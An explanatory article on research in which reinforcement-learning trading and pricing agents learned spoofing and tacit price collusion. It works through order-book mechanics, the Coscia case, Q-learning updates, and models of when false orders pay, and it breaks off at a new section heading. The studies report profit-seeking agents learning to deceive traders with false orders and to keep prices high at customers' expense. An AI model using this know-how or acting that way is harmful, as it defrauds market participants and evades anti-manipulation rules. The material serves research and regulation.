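# Trading and pricing agents that learned spoofing and tacit collusion

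## The markets, the learning method and the two kinds of conduct

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number as its reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Markets suit this method because profit is already a number. Researchers have placed such programs, or agents, in simulated markets solely to make money, and some of the agents learned conduct that a regulator would recognise. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave a stock-trading agent profit as its goal, and it discovered spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete for customers and found that they settled well above the competitive price, although the programs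 exchanged no messages and had no instruction to cooperate.

### The order book and a spoof

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the public list of unfilled offers to buy and sell an asset, with prices and quantities. A trader can add to the list with a limit order, an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, which waits there until someone trades against it or its owner withdraws it. A market order does not wait: it trades at once at the best price on the other side. The remaining message, as *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) sets out, is the cancellation, which removes an earlier limit order. A very small book might look like this:

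| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.03 | 300 |
| Sell | $100.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $100.00 | 250 |
| Buy | $99.99 | 300 |

The best bid, the highest price any buyer offers, is $100.00. The best ask, the lowest price any seller will accept, is $100.02. The two-cent gap between them is the spread, and the mid-price is $100.01. A market maker is a trader who posts offers on both sides of the book and earns the spread.

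Orders at the same price form a queue. Suppose the 250 shares at $100.00 come from an early order for 150 and a later order for 100. If somebody sells 200 shares with a market order, the early buyer gets all 150 and the later one gets 50. A market order to buy 250 shares would use up the 200 on offer at $100.02, take another 50 at $100.03, and raise the best ask by a cent.

Traders also use the order book to predict prices. When more shares are waiting to be bought than sold, the mid-price's next move is more likely to be upwards, as *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) points out. This inference works as long as the waiting orders come from people who want to trade. Traders cannot check that from the public order book, because it is anonymous and shows only the total at each price.

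Suppose a trader owns 100 shares and could sell them immediately for $100.00 each. The trader first enters an order to buy 2,000 shares at $99.99, one tick (the smallest step in price) below the best bid. This raises the total of buy orders from 550 shares to 2,550, against 500 shares for sale. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand, expect the price to rise, and raise their bids to $100.03. The trader sells the 100 shares at that price, cancels the order for 2,000, and makes $3 more than an honest sale would have brought. Whoever bought the 100 shares paid a price inflated by false demand.

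The trader risked having to buy 2,000 unwanted shares, because for a moment anyone could have sold into the false order. The risk was small because a seller would first have had to get through the 250 shares at the best bid and the 300 already waiting at $99.99. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, say that spoofers usually do this, placing false orders just outside the best prices and very probably withdrawing them before a market movement could trigger a trade. If the price climbs, the spoofer has to move the false order up with it. Wang and colleagues also observe that spoofing works only to the extent that other traders base their decisions on the order book. A trader who ignores the book cannot be fooled by a false order, but loses the information in the honest orders.

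A real example of spoofing appears in a July 2013 settlement by the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Panther Energy Trading LLC and Michael J. Coscia*, Coscia's program first offered to sell 17 crude oil contracts at $85.29 a barrel, below every other seller. Within a fraction of a second it entered much larger buy orders at $85.26, $85.27 and $85.28, each above all other bids. Any seller could have filled these false orders, so the scheme relied on speed, rather than a place at the back of the queue, to keep them from being filled. Once the 17 contracts had sold, the program cancelled the buy orders and ran the same routine in reverse, with a small buy order and large false sell orders. On some days it did this hundreds of times in a single futures contract, and it made roughly $1.4 million in about ten weeks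 of 2011. Coscia and his firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. By the CFTC's account, the program carried out their design, unlike an agent that finds the same routine by itself.

### Two sellers and their prices

Price competition needs no order book. Take two sellers of similar but not identical products, each of whom sets a price at the start of every round without seeing the other's choice. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the products cost nothing to make, and let each seller's sales equal 12, minus twice its own price, plus the rival's price. (Published simulations use more realistic demand formulas, such as the logit model of Calvano and colleagues.) Four pairs of prices are enough to see the problem:

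| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| $5.00 | $5.00 | $35.00 | $35.00 |
| $6.00 | $6.00 | $36.00 | $36.00 |
| $4.50 | $6.00 | $40.50 | $27.00 |

The competitive price in this market is $4. If either seller charges $4, the other can do no better than charge $4 too. Economists call this pair of prices a one-round Nash equilibrium, because neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. The competitive price is still above cost, and both sellers earn $32, because their products differ and a customer who prefers one will pay slightly more for it. The monopoly price, which maximises the two sellers' joint profit, is $6. Any price above $4 is supracompetitive, whatever the cause.

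Researchers usually report how far a market has moved from the competitive outcome, scored as 0, towards the monopoly outcome, scored as 1. With a competitive price of $4 and a monopoly price of $6, a price of $5 scores 0.5 on the price index. The profit index applies the same scale to profits. The same market earns $35, compared with $32 under competition and $36 under monopoly, so it scores 0.75. A high profit index may therefore go with a fairly moderate price. Calvano and colleagues use the profit index as their main measure.

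In a single round, $6 does not last. A seller who expects the rival to charge $6 earns most by charging $4.50, and each of them can work this out. Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose both sellers follow the rule "charge $6 if we both charged $6 last round, otherwise charge $4". A seller who cuts to $4.50 earns $40.50 once and $32 in every later round, against $36 in every round for staying put. Which is better depends on how much the seller values later money. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar in the next round. Staying at $6 pays if

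36 / (1 − δ) ≥ 40.5 + 32δ / (1 − δ),

which works out at δ of about 0.53 or more. The same calculation for a rule that supports $5 gives a threshold of only about 0.27, because the temptation to undercut a price of $5 is much smaller. Repeated play can therefore sustain a whole range of prices between the competitive one and the monopoly one, and sellers with less patience can still hold the lower part of it.

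A rule like this is a reward-punishment scheme, a strategy that keeps prices high by using retaliation to make price cuts unprofitable. A few rounds of punishment at $4 may be enough to wipe out the gain from a cut. The sellers need memory, since they can't retaliate against a price cut they have no record of. They also need some concern for the future, because a seller with δ at zero would prefer $40.50 now to any stream of later profits.

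High prices alone do not prove that such a scheme exists. A seller might charge $6 only because it never learned that $4.50 would earn more. Calvano and colleagues stress this point and cite an earlier simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning sellers restricted their output below the equilibrium level, and did so even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Retaliation cannot explain that result, and Calvano and colleagues suspect that the sellers failed to learn. The term tacit collusion should cover only sellers who keep prices above the competitive level through their responses to each other, without any agreement or message.

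### Q-learning

Much of the research on learned pricing, like Byrd's trading experiment, uses Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The designer specifies four things. The state is what the agent observes before it acts, which for a seller might be the two prices from the previous round. The action is what it can choose, such as one of ten permitted prices. The reward is the number it receives afterwards, here its profit in that round. The discount factor δ sets how much later rewards count, as in the calculation above.

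The agent keeps a table with one cell for every combination of state and action. With ten prices and two sellers there are 100 possible states and so 1,000 cells. The number in a cell, written Q(s, a), is the agent's running estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. In most rounds the agent looks up the current state and takes the action with the highest estimate. Then it observes its reward r and the next state s′, and corrects the one cell it has just used:

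new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × highest Q in state s′]

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Calvano and colleagues mention 0.1 as a common choice. Each update changes only one cell, which is one reason Q-learning is slow.

A worked update shows what the formula can pick up. Both sellers charged $6 last round, and seller A now tries $4.50. A's estimate for that action in that state is 700. B has stayed at $6, so A earns $40.50, the largest profit it could have made in the round. The next state is "A charged $4.50, B charged $6", and suppose the highest estimate in that state is 680. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, the new value is

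0.9 × 700 + 0.1 × (40.5 + 0.95 × 680) = 630 + 68.65 = 698.65.

The estimate fell even after the most profitable round possible because the state that follows a price cut has a low value in A's table. That value is low because earlier rounds that started from that state earned poor profits. Someone who knows the market would say that B retaliates, but A's table has no entry for retaliation. If this keeps happening, the estimate for $4.50 will drift down towards 686.5, while the estimate for staying at $6 with a rival who also stays will approach 720, so A will keep its price at $6.

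None of this happens unless the agent sometimes does things that look like mistakes. An action that it never tries keeps whatever value the table started with. Exploration means trying actions other than the one currently estimated to be best, in order to learn their value. In the simplest version the agent picks at random among all its actions with probability ε, and otherwise takes the best-looking one. Calvano and colleagues let ε fade over time according to the formula

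ε = e^(−βt),

where t counts the rounds and β sets the speed. With β at 0.00001, the agent starts out acting entirely at random, still does so in about 37 per cent of rounds after 100,000 rounds, and in about 5 per cent after 300,000. Q-learning has no procedure of its own for deciding how much to explore. The designer decides.

After training, the table determines a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Researchers can switch off learning and exploration and examine this fixed policy, for instance by forcing one seller to cut its price and recording how the other responds.

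A single Q-learning agent is guaranteed to converge to the best possible policy, under suitable conditions on exploration, if the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action and never change. When two agents, A and B, learn side by side, this assumption fails because the consequences of A's actions keep shifting while B is still experimenting and revising its table. Neither agent is guaranteed to settle on a policy or to end with a good one. Calvano and colleagues could establish whether their agents had done either only by inspecting them after training.

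### Where the other people come in

The Q-learning update formula contains a state, an action, a reward and a next state, but no term for other traders or sellers. Their responses to the agent affect the reward and the next state, and the formula does not separate these effects from other influences. Calvano and colleagues write that their pricing agents treat rivals' actions "just like any other possibly relevant state variable". Some methods have the agent predict its rivals' actions, but independent Q-learning does not.

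Byrd's agent trades through an order book. Its state is a handful of yes-or-no facts, including whether it holds stock, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether selling now would reach its profit target. It can buy at the going price, offer to buy slightly below that price, sell everything it owns, cancel its open orders, replace them with fresh ones, or do nothing. Its reward is the gain or loss when it closes a position, minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. Each action is ordinary, and a careful designer might include all of them, but in a certain order they make a spoof: buy, offer to buy more at a slightly lower price, wait, sell, cancel.

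The agent can learn this order of steps, even though the misleading offer costs a fee and earns nothing by itself, because of the last term of the formula. If other traders respond to the offer by bidding the price up, the agent tends to reach a state where selling is profitable. That state acquires a high value, which then passes back to the action that led there. In the calculation, a price rise caused by people misreading an order is the same as one caused by a company's good year, except that the agent can bring about the first. An agent can therefore learn to profit from people's responses without any information that people are involved.

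The designer's choice of states and actions strongly affects what an agent can learn. A seller whose state leaves out past prices cannot punish anyone, and a trading agent that cannot leave orders waiting in the book cannot use them to mislead anyone. When an agent learns to spoof or retaliate, part of that behavior may already have been built into the states and actions it was given.

The trading and pricing research concern different markets and different victims. A spoofer takes money from traders who read the order book, whereas two sellers who both charge $6 gain at their customers' expense. The two are useful to read together because in both, the agent has one narrow goal, to earn money in one market, and its earnings depend partly on other people's behaviour. The designer may think of that behaviour as something the agent should adapt to, but the learning rule does not distinguish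 between adapting to it and changing it. If an agent with such a narrow goal still ends up influencing people in ways that nobody requested, then a narrow goal is a weaker safeguard than it looks, and studying two quite different markets tests this better than studying one.

### Intent and agreement in the law

The legal definitions of spoofing and collusion fit learning agents poorly, for different reasons. The U.S. Code, in *Prohibited transactions*, bans spoofing on US futures and swaps exchanges and defines it as entering a bid or an offer "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone can trade against it. Congress added the ban in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act. Cancelling orders is itself lawful and routine. In guidance from May 2013, the CFTC took the view that recklessness is not enough to establish the required intent, and that a trader may cancel in good faith, for example to withdraw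 the rest of a partly filled order. But a single order can be a violation, and the regulator need not show that the trader meant to manipulate the price.

A table of estimated rewards has no obvious intentions. Byrd thinks a human could hardly spoof by accident but finds it entirely plausible that a learning agent could, and reads the guidance as suggesting that the ban may not cover accidental spoofing. Researchers who study trained agents can instead use a behavioural test, which counts an agent as spoofing if it would be worse off if somebody filled its misleading order. The broader term "quote-based manipulation" covers any strategy that profits by changing the order book with a misleading limit order, even if the trader would not be worse off if the order were filled.

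Cartel law applies to agreements. The *Sherman Act* of 1890 outlawed any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Sellers who settle on a price of $6 by telephone have plainly made an agreement, but sellers who arrive at $6 by noticing how each other reacts generally have not, even though their customers pay the same. In Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson (1993), a case between two cigarette makers, the U.S. Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful", even though a few dominant sellers could use it to keep prices above the competitive level. The Court thought it hard to achieve, since firms that cannot talk must rely on ambiguous signals that their rivals may misread. It was writing about companies run by people, whereas pricing agents can repeat the game hundreds of thousands of times in a simulation. Calvano and colleagues warn that, if such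 agents learn to collude tacitly, they would escape antitrust policy, which typically targets only explicit agreements.

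## Models of when false orders pay

Spoofing works only on traders who use the order book, so a model of spoofing has to describe how they use it. Wang and colleagues built a model in which they scripted the spoofer's routine and let the other traders choose how to trade. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas instead held the other traders' behaviour fixed and calculated the most profitable policy for one market maker. Under many conditions that policy includes false orders, even though nobody instructed the program to mislead anyone.

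### How a false order misleads a trader

Some of the simulated traders in Wang and colleagues' model follow a strategy called zero intelligence. Such a trader estimates what the asset is worth, subtracts a random profit margin when buying or adds one when selling, and posts the resulting price. It may accept a good offer already in the order book, but it infers nothing from other traders' orders.

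The other traders use heuristic belief learning. They remember which recent orders traded and which failed, and from this they estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade. For a buyer considering a price P, the estimate is

chance of trading at P = (B + S) / (B + S + F),

where B counts the bids at or below P that traded, S counts the offers to sell at or below P, and F counts the bids at or above P that failed. The reasoning is that if somebody managed to buy at $99, a bid of $100 would have worked too, and if a bid of $101 failed, $100 would have failed as well. The buyer then chooses the price with the highest expected gain, which is the chance of trading multiplied by the difference between the asset's value and the price.

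For example, a buyer might think the asset is worth $104. If B + S is 6 and F is 2 at $100, the chance of trading is 75 per cent and the expected gain is $3.00. If the counts are 8 and 1 at $101, the chance rises to 89 per cent but the expected gain falls to $2.67, so the buyer bids $100. A spoofer then posts a bid for 200 units at $100, and nobody fills it. Once the order has waited long enough, all 200 units count as failures, which raises F at $100 from 2 to 202. The estimated chance of trading at that price drops to about 3 per cent, and the expected gain falls to 12 cents. The estimate for $101 stays the same because the false order is below that price, so the buyer now bids $101.

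This buyer has wrongly learned that low bids fail, though its valuation of the asset is unchanged. Human traders may reach the same higher bid by mistaking one-sided pressure in the order book for real demand, as Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) suggest. Evidence from real exchanges also suggests that new orders help predict prices. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a neural network to forecast price movements on cryptocurrency exchanges from the size of new limit orders and their distance from the best price. They aimed to detect spoofing as it happens.

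### A scripted spoofer among traders who can adapt

Wang and colleagues simulated markets that each ran for 10,000 time steps with 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Random shocks moved the asset's underlying value, which tended to drift back towards a fixed average. Each trader returned about once every 200 steps, received a noisy reading of this value and an instruction to buy or sell, and replaced its old order with a new one for a single unit. The researchers varied the size of the shocks and the noise in the readings to create nine environments for each number of traders.

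The spoofer arrived at step 1,000, posted a bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid, and moved it whenever the best bid moved. Each side of the book held an average of only 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one, so the false order was far larger than the orders around it. The spoofer also reacted instantly, so nobody could ever fill the order. These conditions favor the spoofer, and the simulation is better evidence of the damage a false order can do than of the risk of placing one.

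The ordinary traders could choose among seven versions of zero intelligence and four of heuristic belief learning. The researchers ran thousands of simulations for each mix of strategies they examined and looked for equilibria, in which no trader would earn more by switching to another of the eleven strategies. They approximated the full markets with games of four or five players to keep the computation manageable, so the shares below are estimates. The search for equilibria let the study test whether a spoofer can still fool traders who are free to stop relying on other traders' orders.

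The table gives some of the results for 65 traders. Surplus is the ordinary traders' total gain from trading, in the simulation's own units. Where the researchers found several equilibria, the table gives the range or both values.

| Shocks and noise | Belief learners, no spoofer | Belief learners, spoofer present | Surplus, no spoofer | Surplus, spoofer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shocks, low noise | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
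| Medium shocks, medium noise | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| High shocks, low noise | 37% | 29% or 0% | 42,455 | 41,815 or 39,502 |
| High shocks, high noise | 89% | 71% | 42,981 | 43,143 |

The number of traders who read the order book usually fell after the spoofer arrived, but in most environments some kept reading it because the honest orders still contained enough useful information to make it worthwhile. A spoofer would therefore still be able to deceive some traders in a market where everyone had adjusted to its presence.

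Spoofing usually reduced surplus only slightly, often by less than 1 per cent. The largest loss in the table, about 7 per cent, occurred in the equilibrium with high shocks and low noise in which every trader stopped using the order book. Most of that loss came from traders losing a useful source of information. With high shocks and high noise, surplus was slightly higher with the spoofer, but the margins of error overlap, and Wang and colleagues call the effect ambiguous.

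Price discovery, meaning how closely trade prices follow the underlying value, was generally better in markets where traders could use belief learning than in markets restricted to zero-intelligence strategies. The belief-learning traders who make prices more accurate also make spoofing possible, so a regulator who discouraged them to protect the market would lose some of that accuracy.

In a separate set of runs, the researchers kept everyone's strategy fixed and added only the spoofer. Prices rose in every environment, more with 28 traders than with 65, and the effect tended to fade as traders collected more readings of their own. With 28 traders, the belief learners lost 184 units of surplus on average, while the zero-intelligence traders gained 19 because they could sell to buyers who were overpaying. With 65 traders, the belief learners lost 238 and the zero-intelligence traders gained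 40.

Spoofing added little to the spoofer's own profit. A spoofer that bought one unit, pushed up the price with a false order and then sold made 206.1 on average in the smaller market, compared with 201.8 for the same trades without the false order. In the larger market it made 50.5 instead of 46.3. Most of the profit came from buying below the long-run average and selling above it, which needs no deception. The gain from spoofing was reliably positive, but this spoofer traded only one unit and did not try to choose a good selling price.

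Gu, Wang and colleagues, in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (2024), gave the spoofer better selling prices and varied the market's liquidity, which is how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price. Their market had 12 zero-intelligence traders, 12 belief learners, a spoofer and a market maker. They made it more liquid by having the market maker post its orders closer together and nearer to the asset's estimated value. The false order was still 200 units at one tick below the best bid, but the price of the spoofer's genuine sell order varied. One version of the spoofer always asked one tick above the estimated value, another used the best price from a systematic search, and a third learned its price by reinforcement learning.

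The searched and learned versions earned much more than the fixed one, at the belief learners' expense. Both earned far less in liquid markets. In the most liquid of the nine settings, the best selling price was 10 ticks above the estimated value, compared with 140 in the least liquid. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the market maker's low-priced sell orders. These orders count as evidence that low bids can trade, which offsets the 200 apparent failures in the formula. They also undercut the spoofer, so buyers who have raised their bids buy from the market maker first.

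The agent in this study used reinforcement learning only to price its real order. Its designers made it post a false order every time, so the study does not show whether an agent that was free to choose would post false orders at all.

### A market maker with seven actions

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas took up that question. The fullest version of their model is in García Arenas's doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (2025). In the model, a learning algorithm makes a market maker's decisions at regular intervals, such as every half-second.

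The algorithm's state has two parts. One is the inventory, the number of shares it holds, which is negative if it has sold shares it must later buy back. The other is the tilt of the book, calculated from the shares waiting at the two best prices:

tilt = (shares at best bid − shares at best ask) / (shares at best bid + shares at best ask).

García Arenas calls the book buy-heavy if the tilt is above 1/3, sell-heavy if it is below −1/3, and neutral in between. The small book in the previous section had 250 shares at the best bid and 200 at the best ask, which gives a neutral tilt of 0.11. A bid for another 2,000 shares at the best price would raise the tilt to 0.84, making the book buy-heavy. In this model the false order is placed at the best price, where it is more likely to be filled than it would be a tick behind.

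The algorithm chooses among seven actions. It can post a one-share or large limit order to buy or sell at the best price, buy or sell one share immediately with a market order, or do nothing. Limit orders expire before the next step.

The reward at each step is

change in wealth − λ × (shares held)².

The model values shares at the mid-price, so wealth rises by half the spread when a limit order fills and falls by half the spread when a market order does. The penalty represents the risk of holding shares when the price moves, and λ sets how averse the market maker is to that risk. The penalty for holding three shares is nine times the penalty for holding one, so the algorithm generally tries to return to holding none. García Arenas counts it as manipulation if an algorithm that is trying to sell its shares posts a large buy order, the book becomes buy-heavy, and the algorithm then posts an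 order to sell.

None of the seven actions is manipulative alone, and García Arenas stresses this as a difference from the earlier model by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, which had the manipulative step built in. The point is fair, but the model assumes that at most one share of a large order can fill, so a large order has exactly the same immediate reward as a one-share order. The designers therefore supplied an order that withdraws itself and whose extra size can only tilt the order book, though they left the algorithm to find a use for that.

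The model also requires the book to stay buy-heavy after the large false buy order is gone, because the algorithm posts its sell order only then. Otherwise, there would be no reason to place the false order. García Arenas argues that the book stays buy-heavy because other traders respond to the large order by adding buy orders of their own, and they do so with a delay, which carries the effect into the next step. In data from the Nasdaq exchange, more new buy orders than sell orders do arrive when the book is buy-heavy.

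Given all this, the thesis proves that a manipulative policy is the best available for some range of λ if four conditions hold:

- Sell orders fill more often the more buy-heavy the book is, and buy orders fill more often the more sell-heavy it is.
- In a buy-heavy book sell orders fill more often than buy orders, and in a sell-heavy book the reverse.
- A large order makes the tilt it aims for more likely than it would otherwise have been, and makes both of the other tilts less likely.
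- The fill probability of a sell order in a buy-heavy book is close to that of a buy order in a sell-heavy book.

For some values of λ, an algorithm that holds shares in a sell-heavy book will then do best to post a large buy order and follow it with a sell order. One that owes shares in a buy-heavy book will likewise do best to post a large sell order and follow it with a buy order. In a neutral book, the proof covers only one of these two strategies, and the fill probabilities determine which.

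### The Amazon example

García Arenas estimated these probabilities for Amazon shares at half-second steps. A sell order at the best price has a 0.045 probability of filling within the half-second if the book is sell-heavy and 0.093 if it is buy-heavy. For a buy order, the probabilities are 0.048 in a buy-heavy book and 0.086 in a sell-heavy one.

Suppose the algorithm holds one share and the book is sell-heavy. The table compares three of its options, assuming that a large order always tilts the book.

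| Action now | Chance that this order fills | Chance that a sell order fills in the next half-second |
|---|---|---|
| Sell one share | 4.5% | about 5.5% |
| Buy one share | 8.6% | about 5.5% |
| Post a large buy order | 8.6% | 9.3% |

The 5.5 per cent is an average over the ways the order book might change by itself in half a second. The large buy order is at least as good as the small one in both columns, so the choice is between the large buy order and the honest sale.

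If the only goal were to sell one share, the false order would at first lower the chance of success, because it uses up a half-second in which the algorithm could have been trying to sell. After two half-seconds, the honest seller has sold with probability 9.8 per cent and the manipulator with probability 9.3 per cent. The manipulator pulls ahead only at the third half-second, with about 16 per cent against 15, and by then it has run an 8.6 per cent risk of buying a second share.

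The bigger attraction is that this "risk" is also profitable. The average spread on Amazon stock was about 1.2 cents, so a limit order that fills on either side earns about 0.6 cents. In a sell-heavy book, a buy order is nearly twice as likely to fill as a sell order. An algorithm that puts little weight on the risk of holding shares will therefore post a large buy order, which is likely to fill by this market's standards and also makes the book buy-heavy. It then posts a large sell order, which is now more likely to fill than a buy order and makes the book sell-heavy again. The thesis's estimates imply that an algorithm that alternates like this gets a fill in about 9.0 per cent of its half-seconds, compared with about 7.6 per cent for one that always picks the likelier side but never shifts the book's balance, so manipulation raises the rate of profitable trades by almost a fifth.

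As λ rises, the best action for an algorithm that holds shares moves from buying more, to posting a large buy order, to posting a large sell order, to posting an ordinary sell order, to selling at once with a market order, although some of these steps can be skipped. García Arenas shows that above a certain λ, the best policy never manipulates, because the risk of ending up with another share outweighs the gain. A cautious market maker is therefore less likely to manipulate than a relaxed one. But λ cannot be very large in practice, since someone who strongly dislikes holding shares would not be a market maker.

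A smaller spread narrows the range of λ in which manipulation can be profitable. If the spread were zero, a market order would cost nothing, and the algorithm could sell immediately without misleading anyone. This fits the finding of Gu and colleagues that spoofing earns less in liquid markets, although the mechanisms in the two models differ.

### When the false order is welcome to fill

The alternating algorithm above often gains when its false order fills, whereas traders and lawyers usually think of a spoofer as someone who hopes the false order won't fill.

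Suppose the algorithm holds two shares in the sell-heavy Amazon book and its large buy order picks up a third. It earns 0.6 cents at once, but its penalty rises from 4λ to 9λ at every step until it sells the extra share. If λ is $0.00001, the added penalty is 0.005 cents a step and would take 120 steps, or one minute, to cancel the gain, so the algorithm is better off with the fill. If λ is ten times higher, the penalty cancels the gain in 12 steps, which is about as long as a sell order takes to fill at 9.3 per cent a step. Around this level of λ, a fill begins to leave the algorithm worse off.

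This arithmetic leaves out discounting and the algorithm's later orders. García Arenas accounted for both by comparing the expected rewards that follow a filled and an unfilled false order. For both Amazon and Cisco, the algorithm did better if the order filled when λ was below a single threshold, and better if it didn't fill when λ was above it. The threshold lay inside the range where manipulation was the best policy.

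The thesis reserves "spoofing" for the case above the switching value. Below that value, the algorithm uses its false order as one half of a round trip. It buys with the large order, then tries to sell quickly into the buy-heavy book that the order created. Both are quote-based manipulation. In 2023, Cartea and colleagues called both spoofing. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, February 2024) presented the round trip as a separate form of manipulation.

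The distinction complicates enforcement because an observer of the exchange would see the same messages in both cases, a large buy order that disappears and a sell order that follows. The cases differ in how the algorithm values a fill, which a researcher with access to the trained agent can compute but a regulator with only trading records cannot. A rule that bans orders placed with the intent to cancel could therefore apply to one agent but not to another that sends identical orders and deceives the same people.

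### Six Nasdaq stocks

García Arenas tested the conditions on Nasdaq data from April 2023 for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, using time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second. He estimated the fill probabilities by adding imaginary one-share orders to the back of the queue at the best price and checking whether the recorded trading would have filled them.

The differences in fill probability come from other traders' market orders. In Amazon's order book, market orders to buy arrived 0.067 times a second when the book was sell-heavy and 0.447 times a second when it was buy-heavy. This fits a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, cited in the thesis, in which trading firms named the tilt of the book as a key input to their algorithms.

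Two of the conditions compare buy orders with sell orders in a tilted book, and both held in all 18 combinations of stock and step length. The condition about similar fill probabilities failed only for Microsoft at a step length of half a second. Manipulation could still be profitable in that case, because the conditions are sufficient for profitability but not necessary.

These tests assumed that a large order always tilts the book. For most of the stocks, the conclusion still holds if the order fails to do so 20 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, whose books change tilt less often on their own, the proof applies only if the order fails no more than about 4 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the step length.

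The study's estimates describe what happened on Nasdaq after the book tilted in the ordinary course of trading, when most of the orders behind the tilt were presumably genuine. No algorithm traded there as part of the study, and nobody placed a false order for it. The estimates support the claim that traders respond to a tilted book, but the model also assumes that traders would respond equally to a tilt that one large order had produced half a second earlier. Turning an evenly balanced Amazon book buy-heavy would have taken roughly 600 extra shares, more than doubling the average queue at the best bid, and some traders might well be suspicious of an order that large.

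### Two market makers

The thesis then puts two such market makers into the same order book. One has a λ of 0.0001 and the other a λ of 0.00001, so the second is much less averse to holding shares. Neither can see the other's inventory. If both post large orders on opposite sides, the orders' effects on the book cancel out.

García Arenas trained the pair in two ways. In offline training, each algorithm computed its best policy as if it were alone, and the two interacted only afterwards. In online training, they started from those policies and continued Q-learning together until neither policy had changed for 100,000 steps. The table shows how many manipulative sequences each algorithm completed, on average, in 50 half-second steps of the Amazon market.

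| Starting shares (cautious, relaxed) | Offline: cautious | Offline: relaxed | Online: cautious | Online: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 30.7 | 32.8 | 21.3 | 32.1 |
| 4 and 4 | 16.2 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| 4 and −4 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 1.1 | 14.4 |

After the two market makers learned together, the cautious one almost stopped posting false orders whenever both began with shares to trade away, while the relaxed one continued. In García Arenas's interpretation, the cautious algorithm had learned to post ordinary orders and take advantage of a book its competitor had tilted, without risking a false order. When both started with no shares to trade away, they used each other's false orders. Large orders on opposite sides almost never met in either kind of training.

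García Arenas calls this coordination, and it did arise without any communication, but the word here means only that the two policies are compatible and seldom interfere with each other. A claim of tacit collusion would need a test of whether either algorithm would retaliate if the other changed its behaviour. The experiment counted orders and did not test this.

The thesis also compares the pairs with each market maker trading alone, and concludes that offline training can leave the two working against each other when they start with the same inventory. This comparison looks unreliable because the thesis gives two different averages, 14.5 and 17.4 sequences, for what should be the same simulation of the cautious Amazon market maker trading alone and starting with four shares. The contrast between offline and online training does not depend on these numbers.

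### What "will learn" assumes

García Arenas writes that algorithms "will learn to manipulate" the order book for suitable values of λ. He proves that the best policy is manipulative, but assumes that the learner finds it. Q-learning does so under standard conditions if the market's probabilities stay fixed. For the single market maker, he ran no learner and instead used policy iteration, which computes the best policy directly from known probabilities. The online pairs started with manipulative policies and only adjusted them. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the market has to find the sequence by chance during exploration, then detect an advantage worth a fraction of a cent per step. Byrd's agent managed this in a different simulated market.

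Whether an agent can learn to spoof also depends on how it trains. García Arenas expects firms to do much of the training offline, because experiments in a live market cost money. But an agent that trains only on a recording of past trading cannot discover that false orders work, since the traders in the recording do not react to what it does. It needs a live market or a simulator that includes their reactions. In this model, the designers supply the reaction by specifying that a large buy order makes the book buy-heavy, and the algorithm works out how to profit from this influence over other traders.

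The assumption that at most one share of the large order can fill makes false orders look safer than they are. By the thesis's figures, the average market order to sell Amazon shares in a buy-heavy book was for about 180 shares. If such an order got through the queue ahead and reached the false bid, it would probably fill more than one share. García Arenas relaxed the assumption by letting two shares fill, with half the probability of one, and the best policy still manipulated. It also manipulated in simulations with a trend in the price, with three price levels on each side, and with a fixed end to trading. The thesis does not test a fill of several hundred shares, where the result might differ because the penalty grows with the square of the inventory.

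The last assumption is that the other traders never adapt. García Arenas accepts that they might, and that the fill probabilities would then change, perhaps without ever settling. He answers that anyone can re-estimate the probabilities and recheck the conditions. That is a reasonable test for a regulator, but it doesn't predict what would happen in a market with many such algorithms.

In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, traders were free to abandon the order book but mostly did not. The researchers also tested belief learners that could ignore orders at the price level where spoofers usually place theirs, and these traders no longer lost a significant amount of surplus to spoofing. The exchange could also protect traders by hiding the best prices on each side of the book, so that a spoofer could not see where to place its order. When the exchange hid one price level in a market with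 medium shocks, a spoofer that could choose whether to spoof stopped entirely in three of the four equilibria. Hiding prices also deprived honest traders of information, and the researchers judged that the benefit outweighed this loss only in markets with moderate shocks.

Those defences worked against a spoofer with a short list of scripted tactics. The algorithm of Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas can look for the best response to whatever the market does, but the traders it deceives don't adapt. None of these studies put a spoofer that learns in the same market as traders who adapt.

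## Experiments in which trading agents learned to manipulate a market

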